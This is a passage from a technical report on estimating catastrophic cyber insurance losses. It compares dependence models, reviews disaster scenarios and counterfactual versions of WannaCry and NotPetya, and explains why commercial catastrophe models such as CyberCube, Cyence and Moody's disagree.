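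In the example of 10,000 firms, the choice of C greatly changes the estimates of rare losses even when the mean and correlation stay the same. With a 1% chance of a shock, the correlation between the losses of any two firms is only about 0.04. The shock model gives a 1-in-200-year loss of $2.08 billion, while a Gaussian copula with the same mean and correlation gives about $1.26 billion. The 1-in-50-year loss, however, is larger under the Gaussian copula, at $710 million compared with about $101 million under the shock model.

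### Self-exciting processes

In a Hawkes process, each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of attacks at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + (sum of φ(t − Tₙ) over all past attacks)

where λ₀ is the background rate, Tₙ is the time of an earlier attack, and φ describes how its influence fades. The area under φ is the average number of further attacks that each attack triggers directly. Below 1, every cluster dies out in the end. Above 1, attacks can multiply without limit. The process can represent criminals who reuse a successful method, or who move from one victim to its business partners. It requires the date of every attack, but no map of who infected whom.

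Attacks can also cluster because they respond to the same outside event. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, added a second sum to the equation, over the dates when new software vulnerabilities became public. They fitted the model to the 2,528 attacks of 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public list of significant attacks. When the model left out vulnerabilities, each attack appeared to trigger 0.61 others. The figure fell to 0.56 when they included vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, and to 0.36 when they used a much larger set of about 17,800 vulnerabilities.

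So at least some of the apparent contagion probably came from a common cause. The average rate can't be used to distinguish the two, because all versions of the model imply about 6.9 attacks a day. Boumezoued and colleagues also tested the method on simulated attacks with a known true figure of 0.71. Leaving out the external events raised the estimate to 1.04, which would wrongly imply runaway growth. Even the 0.36 estimated from the public list may be too high, because the list depends on what gets reported, and a burst of press attention could also look like contagion.

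*An expansion formula for Hawkes processes and application to cyber-insurance derivatives* (2021) warns that insurers who assume Poisson arrivals may underestimate their risk. The warning is right, but the effect can be modest. If each loss among the 10,000 firms triggers 0.61 others on average and the mean stays at $100 million, the 1-in-200-year loss is about $180 million. If each triggers 0.36 others, it is about $144 million. A process fitted to everyday attacks describes how those attacks cluster, but it is not enough to model a rare event on the scale of WannaCry. *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (Jang and Oh, 2020) combines self-excitation with external shocks in one model, but an insurer would still have to find out how large those shocks can be.

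### Epidemics on a network

Epidemic models represent the spread itself. Each firm is a point in a network, and a link joins two firms if an infection can pass between them. A healthy firm becomes infected at the rate

τ × (number of infected firms linked to it)

and an infected firm recovers at the rate γ. In the SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) version, recovery brings immunity, as when a firm installs the missing update. In the SIS version, a firm can catch the infection again. Both suit worms and infections that travel through suppliers.

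These models need a map of the links as well as both rates. Even with the map, solving the SIS version exactly takes 2^N − 1 equations for N firms. That is more than a million equations for 20 firms, so researchers simulate outbreaks instead. When Awiszus and colleagues reviewed network models for cyber insurance in 2022, nobody had calibrated one to real data. Researchers used them for qualitative questions, such as how losses change when many firms connect through one central hub. In *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2026), a paper on insurance that pays by formula, Lopez and Nkameni say that insurers may have no hope of finding out how their clients are connected.

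One way around this is to drop the map and assume that an infected firm is equally likely to infect any other firm. The number of infected firms I then changes at the rate τSI − γI, where S is the number still susceptible. Hillairet and Lopez fitted this version to WannaCry data and let each insured firm's infection rate rise and fall with the number of infected machines worldwide.

The outcome depends heavily on how many other firms each infected firm infects at the start. In the basic model, the outbreak eventually reaches 18% of firms if that number is 1.1 and 58% if it is 1.5. With 10,000 firms, 80 ordinary losses a year and a 1% annual chance of an outbreak, the 1-in-200-year loss would be about $1.8 billion at 1.1 and $5.9 billion at 1.5.

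Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026), in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, show how much an insurer has to assume to estimate losses in euros from a contagion model. They calibrated theirs on victims of the ransomware group LockBit from May to July 2024 and applied it to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. The records did not give the victims' sizes, so they inferred them from the industries that ransomware groups as a whole attacked that year. They also had no data on subsidiaries, so they estimated how many each firm had from its revenue. They then made further assumptions to reduce the model's 672 coefficients to six. One of these was the total number of firms at risk, which they estimated at 14,210.

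Their main result is a 50% chance that the insurer would have to pay up to two days of revenue over a 100-day episode. Relying on this figure would be a mistake.

At the fitted recovery rate, a firm with a single unit is back to normal in about a day and a half, but Jaguar Land Rover needed more than a month. LockBit's victims also did not necessarily infect one another. Ransomware groups pick their targets, so the daily count may reflect how many criminals were at work rather than spread between firms.

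The table compares the versions of the 10,000-firm portfolio that have a mean of $100 million. Amounts are approximate and in millions of dollars.

| Dependence between firms | Median year | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 121 | 126 |
| Self-excitation, 0.61 further losses per loss | 98 | 160 | 180 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation of 0.04 between losses | 32 | 710 | 1,260 |
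| Shock with a 1% chance, hitting 20% of firms | 80 | 101 | 2,080 |
| Shock with a 0.4% chance, hitting 50% of firms | 80 | 100 | 109 |

### Does a larger pool help?

Pooling many independent losses normally makes the average loss per client more predictable. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that it has the opposite effect on Pareto losses with an infinite mean, which are those with a tail index of 1 or less. If X₁ to Xₙ are such losses, and an insurer takes a share θᵢ of each, with at least two shares above zero and all of them adding up to 1, then

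P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

for every amount x above the smallest possible loss. Suppose two insurers each face one loss of at least $1 million, with a tail index of 1. Alone, each has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If they agree to split both losses equally, that chance rises to 11.5%. Each now pays half of every loss but shares in twice as many, and with so heavy a tail the smaller share does not make up for the extra losses. With a tail index of 2, the same agreement would reduce the chance from 1% to 0.62%. The result for infinite means also holds when one event triggers all the losses, as long as their sizes are independent.

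*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) objects that calling diversification harmful when losses have an infinite mean depends on changing the definition of risk. Lower risk usually means that losses stay closer to their mean, which is hardly desirable when the mean is infinite. The point about definitions is fair, but an insurer with a fixed amount of capital still cares about the chance of losing more than that amount, and pooling these losses raises that chance.

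Policy limits matter more in practice, because a capped loss always has a finite mean. In *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*, Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved that pooling can still be harmful if the cap is high and the pool is small, but becomes beneficial again once the pool is large enough. For ordinary policies, a large enough pool is achievable. For example, if losses are at least $100,000, with a tail index of 0.9 and a policy limit of $10 million, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 25% of its mean with 100 independent claims a year, and 2.5% with 10,000.

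Pal and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from 9,015 losses in a public database of data breaches. They estimated a tail index of 0.19, and in their simulations every added risk left an insurer worse off, even with a cap. But an index of 0.19 means that a loss ten times larger is about two-thirds as likely. That is far more extreme than is plausible for company losses, for which the plausible range is about 0.6 to somewhat above 1. For an index between 0.8 and 1.12, which covers much of that range, they found that adding risks to the pool first hurts the insurer and then helps it.

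Their results on dependence are also weaker than they appear. The theorem covers a family of copulas under which very large total losses are about as likely as if the firms were independent, so it does not apply to a shock that hits a fifth of all clients. They find that pooling two losses under these copulas still helps when the mean is finite, but their summary table marks pooling as ineffective for all dependent heavy-tailed losses, including those with a finite mean.

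A common shock limits the value of pooling even without heavy tails. In the example, where every loss is exactly $1 million, the 1-in-200-year loss is $208,000 per client whether the insurer has 10,000 clients or 20,000. In their paper on index insurance, Lopez and Nkameni add a heavy-tailed shock that grows in proportion to the number of clients. Without this shock, an insurer can reduce the safety margin in its premiums as it gains clients, but the shock sets a minimum margin however many clients it has, and the higher price may drive clients away.

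Pooling can still be worthwhile in such cases because it evens out the losses that members suffer separately. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) shows that pooling can reduce members' risk of ruin even when shocks hit all of them, at least if their losses differ only in scale.

An insurer can reduce the shock itself only by spreading its clients over different causes of loss. Lopez and Nkameni recommend balancing a portfolio across cloud providers. Suppose the shock in the example is the failure of a provider that 20% of clients use. If half of those clients used a second provider instead, and each provider had an independent 1% chance of failing, the 1-in-200-year loss would fall from $2.08 billion to $1.08 billion. The insurer would face a failure about once every 50 years rather than every 100, but each would usually be half as large. The insurer would gain nothing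 if both providers relied on the same faulty software.

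## Disaster scenarios and reworked past attacks

The 1-in-200-year loss in a common-shock model depends on how many firms the shock hits, and claims from quiet years contain no information about that. Modellers therefore imagine a plausible event and work out its cost. They choose a cause, estimate how many firms it would hit, for how long, and at what cost to each, and add the losses of other firms that depend on the victims. They then apply the terms of insurance policies to find how much of the loss is insured. The method multiplies these estimates, so doubling the number of firms hit roughly doubles the total.

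### The Bashe worm, step by step

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) describes a worm that arrives by email, encrypts a firm's data for ransom and forwards itself to the firm's contacts. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, helped to found the Singapore research project behind the report, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies did the modelling. In the mildest of three variants, the worm works on one operating system, which runs 43% of the world's devices. In the second it works on two systems that together run 97%, and in the third it also deletes backups.

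The modellers gave each of 22 sectors a vulnerability score from 1 to 5 to estimate the footprint, based on past infections and the strength of the sector's defences. They then set an infection rate for each sector and size of company. In the mildest variant, the rates run from 1% for some mining companies to 9% for the largest education companies. The modellers applied these rates to private companies with at least 20 employees, in countries that produce 92% of the world's output, and estimated that 250,000 companies would be infected.

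How long the disruption lasts and how much each firm loses both depend on the share of the firm's computers the worm reaches. If it reaches fewer than 10%, the firm loses 5% of its daily revenue for the first five days and very little after ten. If it reaches more than 40%, the firm loses half its daily revenue at first and does not fully recover for 30 days. The total loss is half a day's revenue in the first case and 6.9 days' revenue in the second.

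The attack would cost an infected retailer with sales of $1 million a day about $4.5 million. Most of this is lost revenue. Retail has the worst vulnerability score, and infected firms with that score lose 3.2 days' revenue on average, or $3.2 million in this case. The project's guide for insurers adds $350 for each of the firm's computers to investigate and clean up, which comes to $1.3 million for a typical firm of this size. Ransoms add only about $26,000 on average, because the criminals demand $700 per infected device and victims pay for just 4% of them.

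The modellers estimated knock-on losses with a "contagion multiplier" for each sector, derived from data on trade between industries. The multipliers add about 45% to the direct loss in all three variants.

| | Mildest variant | Second variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected companies | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Infection rates | 1–9% | 2–16% | 3–21% |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
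| Knock-on loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Economic loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |
| Insured loss | $10.2 billion | $14.5 billion | $27.3 billion |

The insured share is small because the modellers expected only about 9% of infected companies to have cover and make a claim. In the worst variant, 86% of the cost is uninsured, a gap that Cambridge Judge Business School puts at $166 billion. Business interruption makes up 71% of the insured loss in the mildest variant. A third of that comes from ordinary property policies that did not clearly exclude cyberattacks.

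These insured figures describe the 2019 market, when cyber premiums were $6.4 billion, less than half their current level. From the first variant to the second, the economic loss rises by 87% but the insured loss by only 42%, so applying one fixed insured share to every scenario would be wrong.

### How far to trust the Bashe figures

Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed these assumptions in the GovAI study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* and found that several are hard to check or fit badly with past attacks.

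Dividing the economic loss in Bashe by the number of infected computers gives $2,600–2,800 per device. Halstead and Righetti's estimates are higher, at about $17,000 for NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread from Ukraine in 2017, and $4,000–17,000 for WannaCry. They treat the Bashe figure as some evidence that their own estimates are too high.

A second problem is the cap on spread inside a firm. The Cambridge modellers concluded that worms reach a limit within a company's network, and their top band, "40%+", counts as 50%. But WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the telecoms company Telefónica, and NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. The cap has a moderate effect on the total, though. If firms in the top band lost twice as much revenue as the model assumes, the average infected retailer would lose 4.2 days' revenue rather than 3.2. In the best-defended sectors,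 the average loss would rise by only 12%.

The contagion multiplier is a more serious weakness. It produces 31% of the economic loss, but CyRiM gives only the source of the trade data and not the calculation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the multiplier allows for customers who switch to a rival or buy a month later, both of which would reduce the loss to the economy as a whole. Halstead and Righetti were also unsure what evidence supports the assumed length and severity of the outages.

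Another of their points suggests the scenario could be too mild. Bashe spreads only when somebody opens an email attachment, whereas WannaCry spread without any action by the user. A worm of that kind may reach more firms. Since some of the errors push the total up and others push it down, the Bashe figures are useful for little more than their order of magnitude, roughly $100 billion.

### Three attacks on the insurance market

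An insurer cannot work out from an economic total how much it would pay in claims after such an event. *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) presents a model of insured losses that Beazley, Munich Re and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re built together over about a year. They tested it on 20,000 invented policies chosen to resemble the 1.2 million real ones in a Gallagher Re database, then scaled the results up to a market with $14 billion in premiums.

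The footprint comes from an "attack path" with four stages: getting in, gaining wider permissions, moving through the network and doing damage. At each stage, the model multiplies the share of firms exposed by the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose the combined rates are 20%, 60%, 50% and 70%. Out of 1,000 firms, the attackers get into 200 and do damage at 42. The other 158 lose no business but still pay for an investigation. Small errors in these rates compound from stage to stage. If each of the last three rates were ten percentage points higher, the attackers would do damage at 67 firms instead of 42.

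The interruption loss at each damaged firm is its daily revenue, times the share of revenue lost, times its profit margin, times the number of days it is down. The model calculates this loss for 21 outage lengths, from very short to very long, because using only the average length would miss part of the insured loss. A large company often buys several layers of cover, and an upper layer might pay only for losses above $10 million. If the average loss is $6 million, a calculation using the average would show no claims on that layer, even though some firms will be down for much longer than average and will claim on it.

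Unlike CyRiM, the three companies state their assumptions about knock-on losses. They set the number of firms that lose business because a supplier is down in proportion to the number hit directly, using a factor of 20%, and assume each loses half as much as it would from a direct attack. They do not count ransoms as a separate cost because they doubt that criminals could process payments and keys for tens of thousands of victims at once.

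| Scenario | Type of attack | Model for the scenario | Insured loss | Share of annual premiums | Part of the loss from attacks that stopped partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autolycus | Malware hidden in a widely used software product | SolarWinds, 2020 | $28 billion | 200% | 26% |
| Lernaean Hydra | Worm | WannaCry, 2017 | $35 billion | 247% | 45% |
| Demeter's Curse | Attack on industries that rely on computer-controlled machinery | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $13 billion | 92% | 73% |

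The first two losses are well above the estimate of one year's premiums that Insurance Business attributed to modelling by the same three companies. Even so, $35 billion is about 3% of the $1.09 trillion that insurers would owe if every cyber policy paid its full limit, and Georgiou concludes that the market would survive.

Demeter's Curse costs insurers the least, although each company it damages loses the most. Policy limits cap the large claims, and few firms are in the affected industries. By a rough calculation in the white paper, insurers would lose $14 billion only if 47 giant companies lost $300 million each, or if about 4–7% of all their clients had ordinary losses.

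The companies then tested how much the results would change if they had been too optimistic:

- A footprint 50% larger raises every loss by 50%. Lernaean Hydra would then cost about $52 billion.
- Outages that last 50% longer raise the losses by less than 50%, because policy limits absorb part of the increase and attacks that stop partway cause no outage.
- Higher costs for investigation and recovery also have a smaller effect than a larger footprint.
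- Weaker security at clients increases the losses from Lernaean Hydra and Demeter's Curse but reduces those from Autolycus. In that scenario the malware arrives in a software update, and firms with poor security are slower to install updates.

The footprint is therefore the assumption that matters most, and it comes from expert judgement. Georgiou describes the scenarios as close to the upper bound of what the companies thought technically possible, and hopes that a "quantifiable ceiling" will reassure investors who might put capital into cyber insurance. That ceiling is not very firm, however, because it rises by $17 billion when one judgement changes by half. The companies tested only for errors that would make their loss estimates too low, so the results don't show how much smaller the losses would be in a less extreme version.

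In 2024, Georgiou also expected near-term generative AI to leave the basic nature of these scenarios unchanged, though the companies allowed for AI when they set the parameters. Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 2026 with Claude Mythos. The four stages still apply to an attack that uses such a model, but the success rates may need to change.

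### Reworking WannaCry and NotPetya

The three companies developed their scenarios partly through counterfactual analysis, which estimates what a real event would have cost had one circumstance been different. This has an advantage over inventing an attack entirely, because most of the chain of events has already happened. The method still needs care. In Georgiou's example, moving an attack to critical infrastructure would raise the economic loss but might reduce the insured loss, since policies often exclude failures of power and telecommunications networks.

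WannaCry and NotPetya are good candidates for reworking because luck or design limited both. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a security researcher activated about seven hours into the attack, after some 230,000 infections. NotPetya's makers aimed it mainly at Ukraine. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw they exploited before both attacks, so many potential victims had probably protected their systems. Halstead and Righetti put the actual damage at $1–4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. They then made three estimates of how bad these attacks could have been in 2017.

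Their first estimate assumes that WannaCry had no kill switch and that nobody had installed the patch. It also assumes that infections kept doubling about every 1.2 hours, as they had been, and that damage grew at the same rate from $2 billion. Six more hours would bring the damage to $66 billion, eight hours to $210 billion and ten hours to $674 billion. After 13 hours the worm would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers, at a cost of $3.9 trillion ($3 trillion in their summary).

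The second estimate scales up a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its annual output. The same share of world output would be $408 billion. The third scales up a Ukrainian official's claim that the worm destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million machines, which Halstead and Righetti estimate would cost $25 billion to replace. At the $500 per computer they assume, however, the cost would be $50 billion. Both replacement figures understate the total loss because they exclude lost business.

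Neither Ukrainian claim is reliable. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the same article that quoted the minister. The WannaCry estimate starts from better data, but its upper end depends on two assumptions that would fail in a real outbreak.

One assumption is that the number of infected computers keeps doubling, but growth slows as fewer are left to infect. Defenders also disconnect machines and install patches, and a longer outbreak gives them more time to do so. Halstead and Righetti think these limits make damage above $200 billion less plausible.

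The other assumption is that each infection costs as much as the last. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have shut down, so losing the other 90% adds much less to its losses. Cleaning 100 million machines is also unlikely to cost 100 times as much as cleaning one million, because technicians can reuse their methods. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti also doubt figures above $100 billion.

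A simple calculation shows how much each correction matters. If the worm slows down only because it runs out of new targets, then after 13 extra hours it has infected about 205 million computers instead of 400 million or more. At the same cost per infection, the damage is still $1.8 trillion, so this correction alone does not make the estimate believable. If ten times as many infections also cause only five times as much damage, the total falls to about $230 billion. If defenders also stop the worm after eight extra hours, it falls to about $50 billion. The factor of five is only an illustration, but any similar factor would remove most of the estimated damage.

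Halstead and Righetti estimate losses of about $100 billion for the worst versions of these attacks in 2017. They cite the Bashe scenarios as support, because even those infect only tens of millions of computers. This support is weaker than it seems, because the Cambridge modellers also drew on WannaCry and NotPetya when they designed Bashe.

The same attack might do less damage today. Microsoft said it knew of no WannaCry infections among Windows 10 users, and newer security software can recognise suspicious behaviour even when the malware is unfamiliar. Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion for a present-day worm. But AI could remove some of the limits that held back the 2017 attacks. It could help attackers avoid mistakes in their code and find flaws that have no patch, and it could give this ability to people who want to cause damage everywhere rather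 than in one country.

### Severity without a probability

A scenario gives the cost of an event if it happens, but not the chance that it will. Georgiou says that nobody can objectively assign a probability to the three malware scenarios or estimate one from current data, and describes them only as unlikely but plausible. CyRiM describes its worst variant as equivalent to "the 95th percentile of confidence". This refers to how extreme the assumptions are and does not mean that such an attack has a 5% chance of happening.

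Lloyd's did attach probabilities to a later scenario, an attack on a major financial payments system. *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) puts the headline loss at $3.5 trillion, of which the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

The $3.5 trillion is the average fall in the world's gross domestic product (GDP), or total output, added up over five years, according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. That averages $700 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. Most of the loss would come early, since Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. Insurance would pay for only a small part of the loss, as Carrier Management (2023) notes, and global cyber premiums in 2022 were only about $9.2 billion.

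This attack's loss is also measured differently from Bashe's, so a ratio of 18 to Bashe's worst version doesn't mean it is 18 times as bad. CyRiM mostly counts revenue lost during an outage of up to 30 days, while this attack's loss is measured in GDP. Adding up revenue counts some money twice, because a carmaker's revenue includes what it pays for parts, and the parts maker counts that money as revenue too. GDP counts each stage's contribution only once.

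Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports that Lloyd's modelled a systemic cyberattack at three levels of severity across 107 countries. The mildest would cost $2.3 trillion over five years, with a return period of 30 years. The most severe would cost $16 trillion, with a return period of 1,000 years.

Those return periods cannot come from counting past events because, as Lloyd's acknowledges, nobody has seen an attack of this kind. As with the common shock, quiet years do little to narrow the range. The chance of 30 consecutive years without an attack is 36% if the annual chance of one is 1 in 30, and 97% if it is 1 in 1,000.

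The choice of probability matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. With the same severity, the mildest version of the payments attack adds about $77 billion to the world's average annual loss if its annual probability is 1 in 30, but less than $8 billion if it is 1 in 300.

Even a reliable probability for one scenario would understate the chance of a loss that large, because other events could cost as much. If ten independent scenarios each had a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of costing insurers $35 billion, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 1 in 100. An exceedance curve has to include every such scenario. Georgiou explains that turning the white paper's model into an exceedance curve would require a probability for each value of its parameters, such as the footprint and the length of the outage, and that these probabilities would be hard to validate.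 Halstead and Righetti instead asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters to estimate probabilities for worm attacks directly.

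## Commercial catastrophe models and why they disagree

Catastrophe models supply the probabilities that single scenarios lack. A vendor writes a catalogue of possible events, gives each a frequency, and sells software that estimates what they would cost a particular insurer. Three models have most of the market: CyberCube's, Guidewire's Cyence, and the one from Moody's, formerly RMS. The highest of their estimates for losses across the whole cyber insurance market in a very bad year is more than twice the lowest. They differ mainly because the models use different assumptions about how many firms an event would hit and how often such events happen, and nobody has enough data to measure either.

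### From a list of clients to a loss curve

An insurer first uploads a list of its clients with their revenue, industry, country and policy terms. The model also needs a map of which clients depend on which cloud providers, email services and other shared products. Insurers rarely hold this information, so the software looks up each client's name in the vendor's database. Gallagher's *Evaluation of Cyber Models* (2022) explains that this matching gets worse quickly as clients get smaller. When matching fails, a model may substitute an invented company with similar characteristics or fall back on market shares. The map therefore rests largely on assumptions for small companies, and less so for well-known ones. Two nearly identical portfolios can get different substitutes, and therefore different modelled losses.

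Some models also use a security score for each client, which an outside firm produces by scanning the client's systems from the internet. Gallagher found that these scores differ significantly between security firms and can change many times a year without explanation.

CyberCube's event catalogue had 23 scenarios in 2019, according to Carrier Management (2019). In Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), the most likely scenario is a theft of data from a major email provider. The most expensive, a widespread loss of data from a leading operating system, could cost American insurers up to $23.8 billion. Five classes of scenario produced about 75% of the average annual loss, so that figure depended largely on the frequencies assigned to a few kinds of event.

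Modellers set those frequencies by judgement. Gallagher counts NotPetya as the only notable catastrophic cyber event of the decade before 2022, and one event in ten years is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 400 years to one every two years. Cyber modellers also have no independent source comparable to the US Geological Survey's data, which earthquake modellers can start from.

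Modellers also use judgement to estimate the footprint, because they may know that 2,000 clients use a provider but not how many of them a failure would stop. They use judgement for the length of a catastrophic outage too. They can fit the cost per firm to ordinary claims, at least for the kinds of loss that those claims contain. Matt Harrison of RMS told Gallagher that users could check a model's loss costs against such claims, but that cyber models "should not be statistical" because there is too little data and the risk changes too much.

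Gallagher lists several errors in how models applied policy terms, a step that is arithmetic and that every model should do correctly. Vendors have since fixed these errors. One model in effect applied no waiting period for business interruption. Another calculated ransomware payouts up to the full limit of an upper layer of cover, even when the loss was too small to reach that layer.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and 2,000 of them use one cloud provider. The modellers assume that an outage stops work at half of those 2,000 clients for three days and costs each $20,000 a day. After a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer pays for 2.5 days, or $50,000 per affected client and $50 million in total. The table adds two other events to the catalogue.

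| Event | Annual probability | Clients hit | Insured cost per client | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | 2% | 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Data theft through a software supplier | 1% | 400 | $250,000 | $100 million |
| Malware | 0.5% | 1,000 | $300,000 | $300 million |

If we ignore years with two events, losses reach $300 million in 0.5% of years, $100 million in 1.5% and $50 million in 3.5%. The 1-in-200-year loss is therefore $300 million and the 1-in-50-year loss is $50 million.

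If a second vendor puts the malware event's probability at 2% and agrees with the first on everything else, its 1-in-50-year loss is $300 million, six times the first vendor's, but the two vendors' 1-in-200-year losses are the same. If it instead keeps the 0.5% probability but doubles the malware footprint, its 1-in-200-year loss doubles to $600 million and its 1-in-50-year loss stays at $50 million. The shape of the gap between two vendors' curves can therefore suggest whether they disagree about an event's probability or its footprint.

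Real models contain far more events. Gallagher says the average annual loss typically comes from 10,000 or 50,000 simulations. With 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200-year loss depends on the 50 worst years. That count varies randomly by about seven, so the reported 1-in-200 loss might be 1-in-175 or 1-in-233 under the model's own assumptions. Running 50,000 years narrows this range to roughly 1-in-188 to 1-in-214, but does not correct a wrong event frequency in the catalogue.

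### Three estimates for one market

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which now trades as Marsh Re, has run all three models on the same portfolio. It published the first such estimates for the global market in *Through the Looking Glass* (2023) and newer ones in *Behind the Firewall* (2025).

Nobody has a list of every cyber policy in the world, so the broker built a synthetic portfolio from its own records. For the newer comparison, those records covered 8.5 million policies with $6.2 billion in premiums, which the broker scaled up to a global market of $16.6 billion. It also aligned the three models' settings so that, for example, they all calculated lost income from profit margins and used consistent information about backups and software updates.

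| Comparison | Return period | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 years | $24.4 billion | In between | $5.5 billion |
| 2023 | 200 years | $33.4 billion | In between | $15.6 billion |
| 2025 | 50 years | $24.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2025 | 200 years | $45.6 billion | $24.1 billion | $20.1 billion |

Press reports conflict on the highest 1-in-50-year loss among the 2023 figures. Insurance Day's *Cyber catastrophe event could top $33bn* gives $23.4 billion, while Singh (2024), in *Cyber models’ view of risk ‘not necessarily converging’*, gives $24.4 billion. The higher figure is almost certainly right. *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk*, the American cyber insurer Coalition's response to the 2023 report, puts the gap between the models at close to $19 billion, or 126% of the midpoint, and only $24.4 billion fits both numbers.

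In the 2025 comparison, CyberCube's 1-in-50-year loss is larger than the 1-in-200-year loss in either Cyence's or Moody's model. A loss of about $24 billion has an annual chance of roughly 2% in CyberCube's model and 0.5% in Cyence's. In the worst malware scenario that Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re developed together, insurers would lose $35 billion. The estimated probability of a loss that large depends on which model an insurer uses. A Pareto curve drawn through each model's two points gives a return period of about 110 years for CyberCube, 340 for Cyence and 400 for Moody's.

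The highest estimate of the 1-in-50-year loss is 3.7 times the lowest, while for the 1-in-200-year loss the ratio is 2.3. A disagreement about frequency produced the same pattern in the invented catalogue above. Guy Carpenter attributes it mainly to differences in the average footprint and partly to frequency. The two explanations are compatible, because large footprints for fairly common events would also raise the 1-in-50-year loss.

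Stephen Clark of Guidewire argues in the 2025 report that each year without a major event "tells us something too". Quiet years are evidence that such events are rare, but here too the evidence is weak. It would take nearly 200 quiet years in a row to favour an annual chance of 0.5% over one of 2% by odds of 20 to 1.

The estimates also changed a lot between the two comparisons, although no cyber catastrophe happened in between. CyberCube's 1-in-200-year loss rose by 37% and Moody's by 29%, while the estimated premium rose by 19%. Guy Carpenter attributes the increases partly to large companies buying more cover with lower deductibles and partly to new versions of the models. Anyone measuring AI uplift by comparing model versions would first have to separate it from changes like these.

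CyberCube has since released version 6, which InsurTech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6* describes as a significant advance in handling different regions and threats. The 2025 comparison used version 5.5, so its figures may not match what insurers now see.

### Where the models part

In all three models, ransomware and other malware are the largest source of loss in a 1-in-200-year event. The models differ most on cloud outages. In CyberCube's model, a catastrophic cloud failure costs about as much as a malware event, while Moody's model gives the lowest cloud losses. The disagreement is unsurprising because modellers have had no long, global cloud outage to learn from. Estimates for data theft, which has many precedents, are closer together.

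The mix of costs also differs between models. Clients' own business interruption makes up 13% to 46% of the 1-in-200-year loss, and interruption that starts at a supplier makes up 17% to 35%. The type of cover an insurer would limit to reduce its exposure would depend on the model it used.

The ranking is different for Asia-Pacific, where the 1-in-200-year loss is $8.9 billion in CyberCube's model, $5.1 billion in Moody's and $2.3 billion in Cyence, so Moody's is no longer the lowest. In CyberCube's model and Cyence, the four regions' separate 1-in-200-year losses add up to within 3% of the global figure, as they would if all regions had their worst years together. In Moody's model, the sum is 15% higher than the global figure, which suggests that bad years in different regions coincide less often. An insurer using Moody's model would therefore see more benefit in expanding abroad.

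In *Under the Lens*, published in June 2023, Guy Carpenter also studied disagreement firm by firm. It ran a sample of companies that resembled the cyber market through the three models to get each company's average annual loss. For each company, it calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the three results divided by their mean. It then trained a machine-learning model to predict this number from the company's characteristics and policy terms, and ranked the inputs by how much each helped the prediction.

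On a scale where revenue, the top factor, scores 100%, industry scored 56%, cover for regulators' fines 36% and number of employees 5%. Disagreement was greatest for companies with revenue below $5 million, on which the vendors have little data and fill the gaps in different ways. Above that level, the disagreement was fairly constant.

The three models also divide the world differently:

- CyberCube sorts companies into 21 industries, Cyence into 18 and Moody's into 34, using classification systems that do not translate neatly into each other.
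- For cloud outages, Moody's model has three regions. CyberCube's uses five for footprints and a separate list of countries for costs. Cyence goes down to single countries, and to states and provinces in North America.
- Moody's model offers 16 types of coverage, CyberCube's seven and Cyence five, so the same policy can look different in each.

Vendors also disagree about particular industries. CyberCube's catalogue includes attacks on payment processors that lead to financial fraud, so its loss estimates for shops and restaurants are much higher than those of the other models.

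Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) repeated the exercise on the same 50,000 companies with newer versions of the models. It also measured tail value at risk for 100 and 200 years, which is the average loss in years at least as bad as a 1-in-100 or 1-in-200 year. Revenue again ranked first and mattered even more in the tail. Country rose to second for average annual loss and industry fell to third, but both mattered less in the tail, where an event hits firms of every kind.

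The models disagreed more in the tail, although the analysts had expected them to disagree less there because a fairly small set of large companies causes most of the loss. The analysts attributed this to the vendors' different views of what could cause an extreme event and how large it could get. In recent updates, Guidewire had removed some of the most severe events from Cyence because it doubted that they were plausible, while CyberCube had increased the number of companies hit in its largest scenarios.

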